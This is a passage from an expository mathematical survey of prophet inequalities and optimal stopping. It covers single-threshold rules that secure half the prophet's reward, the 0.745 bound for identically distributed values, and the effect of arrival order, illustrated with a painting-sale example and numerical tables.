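The straight line doesn't seem to come from practice. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, had 2,520 people play a related game only once, after seeing 84 sample values. Each night the player either tried a new restaurant or returned to the best one so far, aiming for the highest total over 7, 14 or 28 nights. Players' thresholds again fell in a straight line, apart from some extra exploration in the first few nights, and their scores were close to optimal.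 Because players could go back, the optimal thresholds differ from the gambler's, so this result is better evidence for the shape of people's rules than for their exact levels.

It is less certain that people hold thresholds in mind at all. In *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, Bugbee and Gonzalez asked some of their 143 participants to state, before opening each of ten boxes, the lowest value they would accept. Participants who stated no threshold found the highest value 46 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who had to obey their stated thresholds and 34 percent for those who could ignore them. These participants didn't know the distribution and earned a bonus only for picking the maximum, so the experiment doesn't test the gambler's game. Still, a seller gains by calculating the threshold, and these results give little reason to expect that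 writing down an intuitive one will help.

### What the calculation needs, and what errors do to it

Computing the thresholds requires the number of values, the order in which they arrive, and the distribution of every value but the first. The first value's distribution affects the expected reward but none of the thresholds. The last value's distribution affects every earlier threshold, because each threshold is computed from the next one.

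An error in a distribution does no harm unless it pushes a threshold past an amount that might appear. Suppose the owner of the painting misjudges the probability that the third buyer will offer 20. If the owner's estimate is p, continuing after the first offer seems to be worth 6 + 10p. The plan stays the same for any p up to 0.4. But an owner who believes that p is 1/2 sets the threshold at 11, refuses even 10, and averages 8, the same as if there had been no first offer.

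With many possible amounts, the damage is gradual, and overestimating the values does more harm than underestimating them. If a gambler uses the table above but the ten values are really uniform between 0 and 0.8, no value can reach the first four thresholds. The gambler earns 0.590 instead of the 0.689 that the right thresholds would give, a loss of 14 percent. A gambler who assumes that the values only go up to 0.8 when they really go up to 1 earns 0.823 instead of 0.861, a loss of about 4 percent. *Contextual Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a 2019 result by Dütting and Kesselheim to show that thresholds calculated from sufficiently accurate estimates of the distributions come close to the best reward.

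Knowing the number of values matters just as much. If the gambler expects ten uniform values but the sequence stops without warning after five, the threshold has fallen only from 0.85 to 0.775. The gambler leaves with nothing 36 percent of the time and averages 0.581, whereas someone who knew there were five would average 0.775. If the gambler expects five and ten arrive, the average is 0.775 instead of 0.861.

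Computing the thresholds for the wrong order can be harmless. For the painting, the thresholds 8 and 4 are optimal whatever order the three buyers arrive in. In Kesselheim's example, the mistake lowers the gambler's average. If the four values arrive in reverse, the one that may be 10 comes last and is worth 3.25 on average, more than any earlier value can be, so the gambler should refuse everything before it. A gambler who keeps the old thresholds often accepts a 3 along the way and averages at most 3.09.

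A gambler who doesn't know the order can use a single fixed threshold, such as Samuel-Cahn's. Correa and colleagues add that with such a rule, the gambler doesn't even need to know which distribution the current value came from.

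## Setting a single threshold that secures half of the prophet's reward

A gambler who keeps the same threshold throughout usually gives up some reward. With the ten uniform values, the best single threshold earns 0.828 on average, while thresholds that fall from step to step earn 0.861. But the gambler has only one number to set, and a short proof shows that a well-chosen one earns at least half of E[max Xi] on every instance.

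### The baseline and the bonus

Suppose the gambler takes the first value that reaches a threshold t, and let q be the probability that at least one value reaches it. The value taken equals t, which Correa and colleagues call the baseline, plus any excess over t, which they call the bonus. If t is a price, the baseline is the seller's revenue and the bonus is the buyer's gain. The gambler collects the baseline with probability q, so it contributes t·q to the expected reward.

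The bonus depends on where the gambler stops. Let (Xi − t)+ stand for the excess of Xi over t, which counts as 0 if Xi is below t. The gambler can earn this excess only by reaching step i, that is, after refusing every earlier value. Hence

E[gambler's reward] = t·q + Σ P(gambler reaches step i) · E[(Xi − t)+],

where the sum runs over all n steps.

Ma (2025), in *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality*, points out that the proof uses independence here. Whether the gambler reaches step i depends only on X1, ..., Xi−1. If those values give no information about Xi, the average bonus from step i is the chance of reaching it times the average excess. Otherwise, this formula can be wrong. Suppose the painting's second buyer offers 12 whenever the first offers 10, and nothing whenever the first offers 6. Each offer still has the distribution in the original table, and the second offer's average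 excess over 6 is still 3. But an owner who refuses 6 from the first buyer never gets any of that excess, because the second buyer then offers nothing.

The rest of the proof doesn't use independence. If no value reaches t, the gambler reaches every step, so the probability of reaching any given step is at least 1 − q. The excesses add up to at least the largest of them, and the largest is at least max Xi − t. Therefore

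E[gambler's reward] ≥ t·q + (1 − q)(E[max Xi] − t).

Take the painting with a threshold of 6, and let the owner refuse an offer of exactly 6. Some offer exceeds 6 with probability 4/5, so the baseline contributes 6 × 4/5 = 4.8. The bonus comes from all three buyers:

| Buyer | Chance that the owner gets this far | Mean excess over 6 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
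| Third | 1/4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The bonus averages 4.2, so the owner gets 9 in all, as much as the best rule earns. The inequality guarantees only 6 because it replaces every probability in the second column with 1/5, the chance that no offer exceeds 6, and replaces the total excess of 7.8 with 12 − 6 = 6. The bonus in the proof is therefore only 1/5 × 6 = 1.2.

The argument also works for values that can be negative, provided that the gambler may leave with nothing. *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations* (Hill and Kertz, 1981) shows how much this condition matters with an example in which the first value is 1 and the second is equally likely to be a large gain or an equally large loss. If the second value is 200 or −200, a gambler who must accept it after refusing the first can average at most 1, while the prophet averages 100.5. A gambler who may leave with nothing can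 average 100 by refusing the first value and accepting the second only if it is a gain.

### Half the mean, the median, and anything between them

Write m for E[max Xi], the prophet's expected reward. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, rearranges the lower bound as

t·q + (1 − q)(m − t) = m/2 + (1 − 2q)(m/2 − t).

The gambler is sure of at least half the prophet's reward whenever the product on the right is not negative. Setting t = m/2 makes the second bracket zero for any q. Setting t to a median of the largest value, so that q = 1/2, makes the first bracket zero.

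The median rule is Samuel-Cahn's. Correa and colleagues trace the other rule to a 1995 paper by Rainer Wittmann on dependent random variables, and say that Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg found it independently. The draft by Correa and colleagues loosely calls this threshold the mean of the largest value, but the proof requires half the mean. The full mean can fail badly. Suppose a single buyer offers 20 with probability 1/100 and 10 otherwise. The mean is 10.1, so an owner who uses it as the threshold refuses every offer of 10 and receives 0.2 on average.

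For the painting, the largest offer is 6, 10, 12 or 20 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Its mean is 12, so half the mean is 6. Its median is also 12, because it is below 12 with probability 2/5 and above 12 with probability 1/5. With a threshold of 6, the owner earns 8 on average if she takes an offer of exactly 6, and 9 if she refuses it. With a threshold of 12, she earns 8 on average if she takes an offer of exactly 12. All three averages are above the guaranteed 6.

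Any threshold t between m/2 and the median also secures half of the prophet's reward. Raising t never increases q. If t is above m/2 but below the median, q is at least 1/2, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least zero. If t is below m/2 but above the median, q is at most 1/2, so neither bracket is negative and the product is again at least zero. The painting's owner can therefore pick any threshold from 6 to 12. Thresholds above 6 and up to 10 earn an average of 9, and those above 10 and up to 12 earn 8. With a threshold just above 12, the owner accepts only the third buyer's 20 and averages only 4.

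Zhang gets a third threshold, also due to Samuel-Cahn, by stopping the proof one step earlier. Let S(t) be the sum of the mean excesses E[(Xi − t)+]. Before the proof replaces the sum with the largest excess, the bound is

E[gambler's reward] ≥ t·q + (1 − q)·S(t).

As t rises from 0, S(t) falls, so t equals S(t) at exactly one level. At that level the right-hand side equals t, whatever q is, so a gambler who uses this balanced threshold earns at least t on average. Since m is at most t + S(t), which is now 2t, the threshold is at least m/2, and it is usually higher. For the painting, S(t) = 15 − 1.2t between 6 and 10, so the balanced threshold is 15/2.2, or about 6.82. The owner can calculate it from each buyer's distribution separately, without working out the distribution of the largest offer. Zhang also shows that every threshold between m/2 and the balanced one secures at least m/2.

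These rules have the same worst-case guarantee but can perform very differently on a given instance. For ten values uniform on [0, 1], the prophet averages 0.909, and the rules compare as follows.

| Threshold | Level | Expected reward | Share of the prophet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 0.455 | 0.727 | 80% |
| Balanced | 0.642 | 0.811 | 89% |
| Best single level | 0.725 | 0.828 | 91% |
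| Median | 0.933 | 0.483 | 53% |

The median rule does poorly here because it leaves the gambler with nothing half the time. If the gambler takes the last value whatever it is, the rule earns 0.717 instead. This change makes little difference to the other rules in the table because they rarely leave the gambler with nothing.

The median can also be the better choice. Suppose one buyer is sure to offer 6.01 and a second is sure to offer 12. Half the mean is 6, so an owner who uses that threshold takes the 6.01, just over half of what the prophet gets. The median is 12, so an owner who uses it waits and gets 12. Half the mean tends to be low when the largest value is predictable, and the median tends to be high when there are many values of similar size. A gambler who knows the distributions can calculate the reward from several thresholds in the range and use the best, but the guarantee holds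 without this comparison.

### When a value equals the threshold

Values often come in round numbers, so one may equal the threshold t exactly. The gambler can take it, refuse it or toss a coin to decide. The proof works for all three choices as long as q is the probability that the gambler takes something. This is the probability that some value is at least t if the gambler takes ties, or strictly above t if the gambler refuses them.

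If the threshold is half the prophet's expected reward, the guarantee holds whether the chooser takes or refuses a value equal to the threshold, because it doesn't depend on q. For the painting, the expected reward is 8 or 9 depending on whether the chooser takes or refuses a 6, and both are above the guaranteed 6.

With the median as the threshold, the guarantee can depend on whether the owner accepts offers equal to it. At a threshold of 12, q is 3/5 if the owner takes ties and 1/5 if the owner refuses them. Neither rule gives q = 1/2, because the largest offer is exactly 12 with probability 2/5. An owner who refuses ties averages 4, a third of the prophet's 12. In general, the lower bound is at least min(q, 1 − q) × m, so a rule with q between 0.4 and 0.6 still guarantees 40 percent of the prophet's reward, but a rule with q = 1/5 guarantees only 20 percent.

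A coin can bring q to exactly 1/2. If the owner accepts an offer of 12 with probability 3/4, the chance of a sale is 1/5 + 2/5 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the average is 7. But Ma shows that the gambler can secure half without the coin. The bound t·q + (1 − q)·S(t) is a weighted average of t and S(t). It is at least m/2 when q = 1/2, and shifting weight towards the larger of t and S(t) can only raise it. The gambler should therefore take ties if t is larger than S(t) and refuse them otherwise. At 12, S(t) is 1.6, so the owner should take ties. This explains Samuel-Cahn's finding that at least one of the two ways of handling ties always works.

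A coin can still earn more than either fixed choice when several values may equal the threshold. Take again the two values that are equally likely to be 1 or 2, with a threshold of 1. If the gambler accepts a 1 with probability r, the expected reward is

1.5 + r(1 − r)/4.

Always accepting a 1 and always refusing it both earn 1.5, while a fair coin earns the 25/16 mentioned earlier. The coin does better because it lets the gambler sometimes refuse a 1 at the first step for a chance of a 2 and sometimes accept a 1 at the second step, which neither fixed choice allows. When only one value can equal the threshold, as in the painting example, the expected reward is linear in r, so one of the two fixed choices is always at least as good as a coin.

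Proofs often assume that ties never happen. Correa and colleagues justify this by adding a tiny random amount to each value to rule out ties, then letting the added amounts shrink to zero. In the limit, the thresholds settle at fixed levels, and the added randomness becomes a coin toss that decides whether the gambler accepts a value equal to the threshold. Threshold rules can therefore guarantee the same fraction of the prophet's reward with ties as without, as long as the gambler may toss coins.

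### Why no rule can guarantee more than half

The standard example has two values. The first is certain to be 1. The second is a long shot that pays 1/ε with a small probability ε and otherwise nothing, so its mean is also 1. A gambler who takes the first value gets 1, and a gambler who waits gets 1 on average. Mixing the two with a coin also gives 1, so every rule that always takes one value or the other earns exactly 1. The prophet takes the long shot when it pays and the sure 1 otherwise, for an average of

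ε × 1/ε + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε.

The ratio is 1/(2 − ε), which is 0.526 for ε = 1/10, 0.503 for ε = 1/100 and 0.5003 for ε = 1/1000. Any proposed guarantee above one half fails once ε is small enough.

The gambler in this example knows both distributions and plays optimally, but has to decide whether to take the 1 before seeing the long shot's value. Foresight nearly doubles the prophet's reward because the prophet gives up the 1 only in the rare cases when the long shot succeeds. If the long shot came first, the gambler could take it when it succeeded and otherwise take the 1, matching the prophet.

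### Reducing every instance to the worst one

Hill and Kertz proved the inequality in 1981 by showing that the example above is the worst possible case. Their argument turns any instance, step by step, into a sure amount followed by a long shot, and no step raises the ratio of the gambler's expected reward to the prophet's. The argument concerns the best stopping rule and doesn't produce a single threshold.

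The first step replaces X1 with a sure amount λ = G2, the worth of refusing the first value and continuing. Before the change, the gambler's expected reward is

E[max(X1, λ)] = λ + E[(X1 − λ)+].

Replacing X1 with λ reduces the gambler's expected reward to λ, a loss of D = E[(X1 − λ)+]. The prophet loses at most D, because max(X1, b) ≤ max(λ, b) + (X1 − λ)+ for any amount b. When the ratio of the gambler's reward to the prophet's is below 1, subtracting D from both makes it smaller, and it falls further if the prophet loses less than D.

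The second step replaces the last two values with one long shot whose mean is Gn−1, the worth of those two values to a gambler who gets that far. The gambler's reward doesn't change, since every earlier decision depends only on that worth. The prophet gains or breaks even. Let Y be the largest of the values before those two, including the sure λ. When the long shot is rare enough, the prophet collects nearly all of Y and all of the long shot's mean, so the new average approaches E[Y] + Gn−1. By backward induction,

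Gn−1 = E[Xn] + E[(Xn−1 − E[Xn])+].

The sure amount λ is at least E[Xn], because the gambler could have waited for the last value, and Y is at least λ. The excess of Xn−1 over E[Xn] is therefore at least its excess over Y. Since E[Y] + E[(Xn−1 − Y)+] is the mean of the larger of Y and Xn−1, the prophet's new average is at least

E[max(Y, Xn−1)] + E[Xn],

which is more than the average of the largest of all the original values.

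Each round reduces the number of values by one, so repeated rounds bring any instance down to two. The gambler then gets at least the larger of the two means, which is at least half their sum. The prophet gets less than that sum, so the gambler gets more than half of what the prophet gets.

For the painting, one round is enough. Continuing after the first offer is worth 8, which is also the mean of the long shot that replaces the last two buyers. The third row of the table uses a long shot that pays 800 with probability 1/100.

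| Offers | Gambler | Prophet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 9 | 12 | 0.750 |
| A sure 8, then the second and third buyers | 8 | 12 | 0.667 |
| A sure 8, then 800 with probability 1/100 | 8 | 15.92 | 0.503 |

The first step hurts the gambler by removing the variation in the opening offer, so hearing it before deciding no longer helps. The second does so by concentrating the later value in a rare event, which the prophet can exploit without often giving up the sure amount. An instance can come close to one half only if it has both features, and the painting has only a weak form of each.

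Hill and Kertz also showed that the best rule earns strictly more than half of the prophet's reward whenever there are at least two values, all with positive finite means. The ratio can be arbitrarily close to one half. A single threshold set at half of the prophet's expected reward can earn exactly half. For example, if one buyer is sure to offer 6 and the next is sure to offer 12, the threshold is 6, so the owner accepts the first offer and gets half of the prophet's 12.

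The thresholds from backward induction also lead to a very short proof, which Ma gives. Each value adds Gi − Gi+1 = E[(Xi − Gi+1)+] to the gambler's prospects, where Gn+1 counts as 0, so these amounts add up to G1. For the painting, they are 1, 4 and 4. No later worth exceeds G1, and raising the level in each term to G1 can only make the excess smaller, so

G1 ≥ Σ E[(Xi − G1)+] ≥ m − G1,

and G1 is at least m/2. Ma extends this argument to an item that comes back after a known period, such as a rental car, and the gambler still gets at least half. Another proof compares the gambler with the ex-ante relaxation, an upper bound on the prophet's reward that limits only the expected number of values taken.

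### What the half covers in practice

The guarantee applies to the average, so a single sale can still go badly. With a threshold of 6, refusing ties, the painting's owner averages 9 but fails to sell one time in five. The owner has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 20, compared with the prophet's 1 in 5, because an earlier buyer usually takes the painting. The average is a poor guide for someone who needs at least 20, perhaps to pay off a debt.

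A median threshold with q exactly 1/2 gives some protection at every level. Correa and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Weinberg with a proof that, for every amount x, such a gambler is at least half as likely as the prophet to get more than x. For x below the threshold, the gambler gets more than x whenever there is a sale, which happens half the time, and half the prophet's chance can't exceed one half. For x at or above the threshold, the gambler reaches every step with probability at least 1/2, so the chance of getting more than x is at least

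1/2 × (P(X1 > x) + ... + P(Xn > x)),

and this sum is at least the chance that the largest value exceeds x. The owner who accepts 12 with probability 3/4 gets the 20 with probability 1/8, more than half of the prophet's 1/5. The same owner averages only 7, so protection at the high end has a price.

This stronger guarantee can require the coin. Suppose a sure offer of 1 comes before one that pays 1000 with probability 1/1000 and nothing otherwise. The median of the larger offer is 1, so the threshold is 1. An owner who accepts ties never gets the 1000, and an owner who rejects ties gets nothing 999 times in a thousand. Both average 1, about half of the prophet's 1.999. But only an owner who tosses a coin to decide whether to take the 1 has at least half of the prophet's chance of getting something and at least half of the prophet's chance of getting the 1000.

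The half-mean and balanced thresholds, like the median, are the same for every order of arrival, but the owner's average reward can vary with the order. An owner who sets the threshold at 6 and refuses offers equal to it averages 9 when the buyers come in the original order, 10.8 when they come in reverse, and something in between for the other four orders.

The proof still holds if an opponent sees all the amounts in advance and picks the order that is worst for the gambler. Livanos's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* states the theorem in this form. If Xi is the only value to reach t, the gambler takes it in any order. The chance that no other value reaches t is at least 1 − q and doesn't depend on Xi, so the bound on the bonus still holds. The opponent does best by presenting the smallest acceptable value first. The painting's buyers already come in that order, because the amounts above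 6 are 10, 12 and 20, so this opponent can't push the owner's average below 9.

The gambler can also set the threshold at random. Zhang shows that a threshold drawn from the distribution of the largest value, independently of the actual values, secures half of the prophet's reward on average. A gambler with only one past observation from each distribution can produce such a threshold by taking the largest observation. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) analyzes this method.

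## When all values come from the same distribution

The gambler's worst case, a sure amount followed by a long shot, needs two different distributions. A seller often cannot tell one buyer from the next, and so has only one distribution for all of them. The values are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. The order of arrival no longer matters, and the best stopping rule earns at least 0.745 of the prophet's reward instead of one half. A gambler who uses one fixed threshold, however, is still guaranteed only one half unless he decides at random whether to accept a value equal to the threshold.

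### A fixed threshold can still earn only half

The textbook draft by Correa and colleagues gives an example and credits the observation behind it to Samuel-Cahn. Each of n values is n with probability 1/n² and otherwise 1. A gambler with a threshold of 1 or less takes the first value, which averages less than 1 + 1/n. With a higher threshold, the gambler earns n if it appears and otherwise nothing. The chance that n appears is at most n × 1/n² = 1/n, so this rule averages at most 1. The prophet almost always gets 1, but the rare n raises the prophet's average to at least 2 − 2/(n + 1).

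Now let the gambler set the threshold at 1 and accept each 1 with probability 1/n.

| n | Take the first 1 | Refuse every 1 | Take a 1 with probability 1/n | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.99 |

Without the coin, the gambler must either stop at once, which gives up nearly every chance of an n, or reject every 1. With the coin, the gambler stops at some point with probability close to 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, where e is about 2.718. When the gambler does stop, the value taken averages nearly 2, so the expected reward approaches 2 × 0.632 = 1.26.

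In this example, a gambler who refuses every 1 but takes the last value regardless does as well as the prophet. Suppose instead that each value is n with probability 1/n², 1 with probability 1/√n and otherwise 0. Taking the last value then hardly helps, because it is usually 0. As n grows, the expected value of each fixed rule again approaches 1, and the prophet's again approaches 2.

### The level that one value in n reaches

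The gambler should set a threshold that each value has probability exactly 1/n of reaching. If no threshold gives exactly that probability, the gambler can flip a weighted coin to decide whether a value equal to the threshold counts, so that each value still has a 1/n chance of qualifying. On average, this rule earns at least 0.632 of the prophet's average reward, for every distribution and every n.

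The proof compares the chances of getting large amounts instead of comparing averages directly. A reward A is said to α-stochastically dominate a reward B if, for every amount z,

P(A ≥ z) ≥ α · P(B ≥ z).

Correa and colleagues call this approximate stochastic dominance. The median rule with a coin is a case with α = 1/2, because it gives the gambler at least half of the prophet's chance of exceeding any amount. If P(A ≥ z) ≥ α · P(B ≥ z) for every z, then E[A] ≥ α · E[B], because the mean of a non-negative reward X is the area under the curve of P(X ≥ z).

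Let t be the threshold and let c = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, the probability that at least one value reaches t. For any amount z up to t, the gambler gets at least z whenever some value reaches t, so the gambler's chance of getting at least z is at least c. The prophet's chance is at most 1, so the gambler's chance is at least c times the prophet's.

For z above t, the gambler must reach step i and then find a value of at least z there. The chance of reaching step i is (1 − 1/n)^(i−1), since the gambler refuses each earlier value with probability 1 − 1/n. Adding up the steps gives

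P(gambler gets at least z) = P(X1 ≥ z) · [1 + (1 − 1/n) + ... + (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)] = c · n · P(X1 ≥ z).

The chance that the largest value is at least z is at most n · P(X1 ≥ z), so the gambler again has at least c times the prophet's chance. The factor c is 0.75 for two values and 0.651 for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows but never goes below it.

For ten values uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.9. The gambler accepts a value with probability 0.651, and accepted values average 0.95, so the expected reward is 0.619. That is 68 percent of the prophet's 0.909, slightly above the guarantee but well below the 91 percent that the best single threshold achieves. The threshold is set high to protect against distributions in which most of the reward comes from rare, large values, which the uniform distribution does not have.

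The survey by Correa and colleagues gives an even shorter proof. Let R(q) be the average reward from a step at which the gambler accepts only the highest amounts, which together have probability q. For the uniform values, R(0.1) = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Raising q adds smaller and smaller amounts, so R rises more and more slowly. The prophet, who takes one value, therefore averages at most n · R(1/n), which is 0.95 for the ten uniform values. This bound is the ex-ante relaxation for identically distributed values. The gambler with the 1/n threshold averages exactly c times this bound.

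### Why no single threshold does better

Correa and colleagues adjust the earlier example to show that 0.632 is the limit. Each value is n/(e − 1) with probability 1/n², and otherwise (e − 2)/(e − 1), about 0.418. For large n, the rare amount adds about 0.582 to the prophet's average, bringing it to 1.

A gambler who refuses the common amount earns 0.582. If the gambler instead uses a coin that makes the chance of taking any given value y/n, the probability of taking something is close to 1 − e^(−y), and the value taken averages about 0.418 + 0.582/y. Lowering y raises this average but also raises the chance of taking nothing. The expected reward is highest at y = 1, where it is 0.632, compared with 0.622 at y = 1/2 and 0.613 at y = 2. In the earlier example, where the common and rare amounts contributed equally, the best coin had y near 1.8 and earned 0.649 of the prophet's reward. The unequal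 split here lowers the best coin's share to 0.632.

Setting a different threshold for each buyer in advance doesn't help either when the buyers arrive in random order. In *Posted Price Mechanisms and Optimal Threshold Strategies for Random Arrivals*, Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2021) proved that no such rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, even for i.i.d. values. To do better, the gambler needs thresholds that depend on how much of the sequence remains.

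### How falling thresholds reach 0.745

With the 1/n threshold, the gambler will accept the same mediocre value at the first step as at the last. A better rule sets a higher threshold early on, while many chances remain. The proof in the textbook draft finds the right schedule of thresholds by first setting the probability that the gambler is still in the game at each moment.

Let t run from 0 at the start of the sequence to 1 at the end, and let h(t) be the probability that the gambler has taken nothing by time t. Choosing h determines the thresholds. A gambler who reaches step i must refuse that value with probability h(i/n)/h((i−1)/n), so the threshold is the number that a value falls below with that probability. The acceptance rate r(t) = −h′(t)/h(t) is roughly n times the chance of taking the next value. A fixed threshold that each value exceeds with probability 1/n gives a rate of 1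 throughout, and falling thresholds give a rising rate.

Now choose an amount z. Let F(z) be the probability that a single value is below z, and let g = −n ln F(z), which for large n is close to the expected number of values that reach z. The prophet gets at least z with probability 1 − F(z)^n = 1 − e^(−g). The gambler can get it in two ways. Until the time s when the acceptance rate rises to g, the threshold is above z, so anything the gambler takes is large enough. This happens with probability 1 − h(s). After s, the gambler accepts some smaller amounts too, and gets at least z only by meeting such a value while still in the game. Such values arrive at rate g, so this adds g times the area under h from s to 1. The sum is exact for very long sequences, and Correa and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound for every n. Dominance with factor α therefore holds if

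1 − h(s) + g · ∫ₛ¹ h(t) dt ≥ α(1 − e^(−g))

for every s and g.

To find the best h, write y(s) for the area under h from s to 1, divided by α, so that h(s) = −α · y′(s). For a given s, the inequality is tightest when g = −ln y(s). Requiring equality there gives the differential equation

y′ = y ln y − y + 1 − 1/α.

The gambler is certain to be in the game at the start, so h(0) = 1, and the equation then requires y(0) = 1. No area remains at the end, so y(1) = 0. The solution must therefore fall from 1 to 0 in exactly one unit of time, which means that

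∫₀¹ dy / (y − y ln y + 1/α − 1) = 1.

Only one α satisfies this, and it is about 0.745. For a larger α, y would fall too slowly to reach 0 before the sequence ended.

The next table gives the chance, in a long sequence, that the gambler has not yet accepted a value. The last column is for a slightly weaker rule, for which h(t) is cos(1.306t). *Order-based Prophet Inequalities* (Fang, Mehta and Maddirala, 2021) presents that rule's thresholds in this form.

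| Share of the sequence gone | Fixed 1/n threshold | 0.745 rule | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| 1/2 | 61% | 81% | 79% |
| 3/4 | 47% | 56% | 56% |
| All | 37% | 25% | 26% |

The 0.745 rule accepts almost no values at first. Its acceptance rate passes that of the fixed threshold about halfway through and then grows without bound, so the gambler ends up with nothing a quarter of the time, compared with more than a third under the fixed threshold.

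For the ten uniform values, this schedule sets thresholds that fall from 0.993 to 0.654 and earns 0.681 on average, or 75 percent of the prophet's reward. Backward induction earns 0.861, or 95 percent. Backward induction always earns at least as much as the schedule, so it has the same 0.745 guarantee, and a gambler who can compute it has no reason to use the schedule. The schedule is useful mainly for proving the guarantee, which would be hard to do directly for backward induction because its thresholds change with every distribution.

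### The worst distribution for two values

No rule can guarantee more than about 0.745 of the expected maximum for every n, but short sequences allow more. For two values, the worst distribution is the one that minimizes the ratio of the gambler's expected reward to the expected maximum. By backward induction, the best rule is to accept the first value if it exceeds the mean and otherwise take the second. The expected reward is therefore the mean plus the average amount by which the first value exceeds it, counted as zero when the first value is below the mean.

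Suppose we spread out the amounts above the mean, keeping their average, until each is either the mean or a huge, very unlikely amount. Suppose we also spread out the amounts below the mean, again keeping their average, until each is either the mean or 0. These changes leave the gambler's average reward the same and can't lower the prophet's, so the worst case has only these three amounts. If the mean is 1, the ratio of the gambler's reward to the prophet's is lowest when the probability of drawing 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The huge amount then contributes the other 0.414 of the mean. The gambler averages 1.414 and the prophet 1.657, a ratio of 0.854.

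Hill and Kertz (1982), in *Comparisons of Stop Rule and Supremum Expectations of I.I.D. Random Variables*, found the exact worst ratio for every n. Their formula involves a number x between 0 and 1. Starting with w = x/(n − 1), replace w by

(n/(n − 1)) · w^((n−1)/n) + x/(n − 1)

n − 1 times in a row. The right x is the one for which the final result is 1, and the worst ratio is 1/(1 + x). For n = 2, the condition is x + 2√x = 1, so x = 0.172 and the ratio is 0.854, as above.

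| Number of values | Fraction the best rule guarantees |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.769 |
| 10,000 | 0.746 |

An owner with three buyers whose values come from the same distribution can thus expect at least 82 percent of the prophet's average, compared with 50 percent when the distributions differ.

### Thirty-five years to settle the constant

Hill and Kertz expected these ratios to fall steadily towards a limit, which they guessed to be at least e/(e + 1), or 0.731. They could prove only that the ratio never drops below 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. Samuel-Cahn's 1984 paper reported that Kertz had found the limit to be 0.745. Kertz published the proof in *Stop rule and supremum expectations of i.i.d. random variables* (1986), which also describes every possible pair of expected rewards for the gambler and the prophet when the values lie between 0 and 1. But Kertz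 could not show that the ratios fall steadily, so the ratio for some n might still have been below the limit, and 0.632 remained the best guarantee that covered every n.

It stood until 2017, when Abolhassani, Ehsani and colleagues used the cosine rule to guarantee 0.738 for all sufficiently large n in *Beating 1-1/e for Ordered Prophets*. The textbook draft lists their result as 0.731, but that is Hill and Kertz's conjectured figure, which they improved on. The same year, Correa, Foncea and others independently reached 0.745 for every n in *Posted Price Mechanisms for a Random Stream of Customers*, the conference version of the 2021 paper. Together with Kertz's limit, this settled the constant. Pieter Allaart had obtained the same number in 2007 for a game in which values arrive at random times and the gambler doesn't know how many will come. Liu, Leme and colleagues (2020) reached it by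 a different method in *Variable Decomposition for Prophet Inequalities and Optimal Ordering*.

The 2017 rule chooses acceptance probabilities and then converts them into thresholds for the distribution at hand. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into n intervals that depend only on n, and draws one probability from each. With two values, the first probability is uniform between 0 and 0.586 and the second is uniform between 0.586 and 1. The gambler then earns, on average, the same fraction of the prophet's reward for every distribution, 0.854. If the two values are uniform between 0 and 1, the gambler earns 0.569 on average, compared with 0.625 for a gambler using backward induction.

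*Prophet Secretary* (2017) derives the fraction this rule guarantees for n values and compares it with Hill and Kertz's exact ratio. Both approach 0.745 as n grows. The gambler must know the common distribution to turn the rule's probabilities into thresholds, or else estimate the thresholds from samples.

### Measuring the gap as a difference

Hill and Kertz also bounded the difference between the prophet's and the gambler's average rewards, because a ratio gives little information about the amount at stake when the values have a known upper limit. For i.i.d. values between 0 and 1, the best rule comes within 1/4 of the prophet, and they found the exact largest gap for each n. For two values, the largest gap is 1/16. The same spreading argument leads to the worst distribution, in which each value is 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each and 1/2 otherwise. The gambler then averages 0.625 and the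 prophet 0.6875. If offers for a painting could range from 0 to 20, an owner with two buyers whose offers are i.i.d. would gain at most 1.25 on average from foresight.

*Exact Finite-Horizon Difference Prophet Inequalities for Randomized Single-Threshold Rules* (2026) solves the corresponding problem for a gambler who uses one threshold, decides at random whether to accept a value equal to it, and takes the last value if they have accepted none before it. For each n, an equation with a single root determines both the largest possible gap and the probability with which the gambler should accept each value before the last. That probability is the same for every distribution, and only one distribution attains the largest gap.

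## When values arrive in random order or the chooser picks the order

If the painting's three buyers came in reverse order, the owner could do as well as the prophet. Backward induction gives the owner's best average for each of the six possible orders.

| Order of buyers | Best rule earns |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 9.4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11.2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 |

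The prophet averages 12 whatever the order. If all six orders are equally likely and the owner learns the order at the start, the owner averages 10.33.

The owner benefits from meeting the risky buyers first. Buyer 3 usually offers nothing, but an owner who hears this at the start can still sell to either of the other two. Buyer 1 always offers at least 6, so that offer is most useful as a fallback at the end. In the order 3, 2, 1, the first offer above zero is always the largest of the three. In the order 1, 2, 3, the owner must accept or reject the safe offer before learning whether a better one is coming.

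Suppose one value is a sure 1 and the other is a long shot whose mean is 1. The gambler gets 1 on average if the sure value comes first and almost 2 if the long shot does. A random order therefore gives about 1.5 on average, or about three quarters of the prophet's reward, so no rule for random order can guarantee more than 3/4.

### One threshold for a random order

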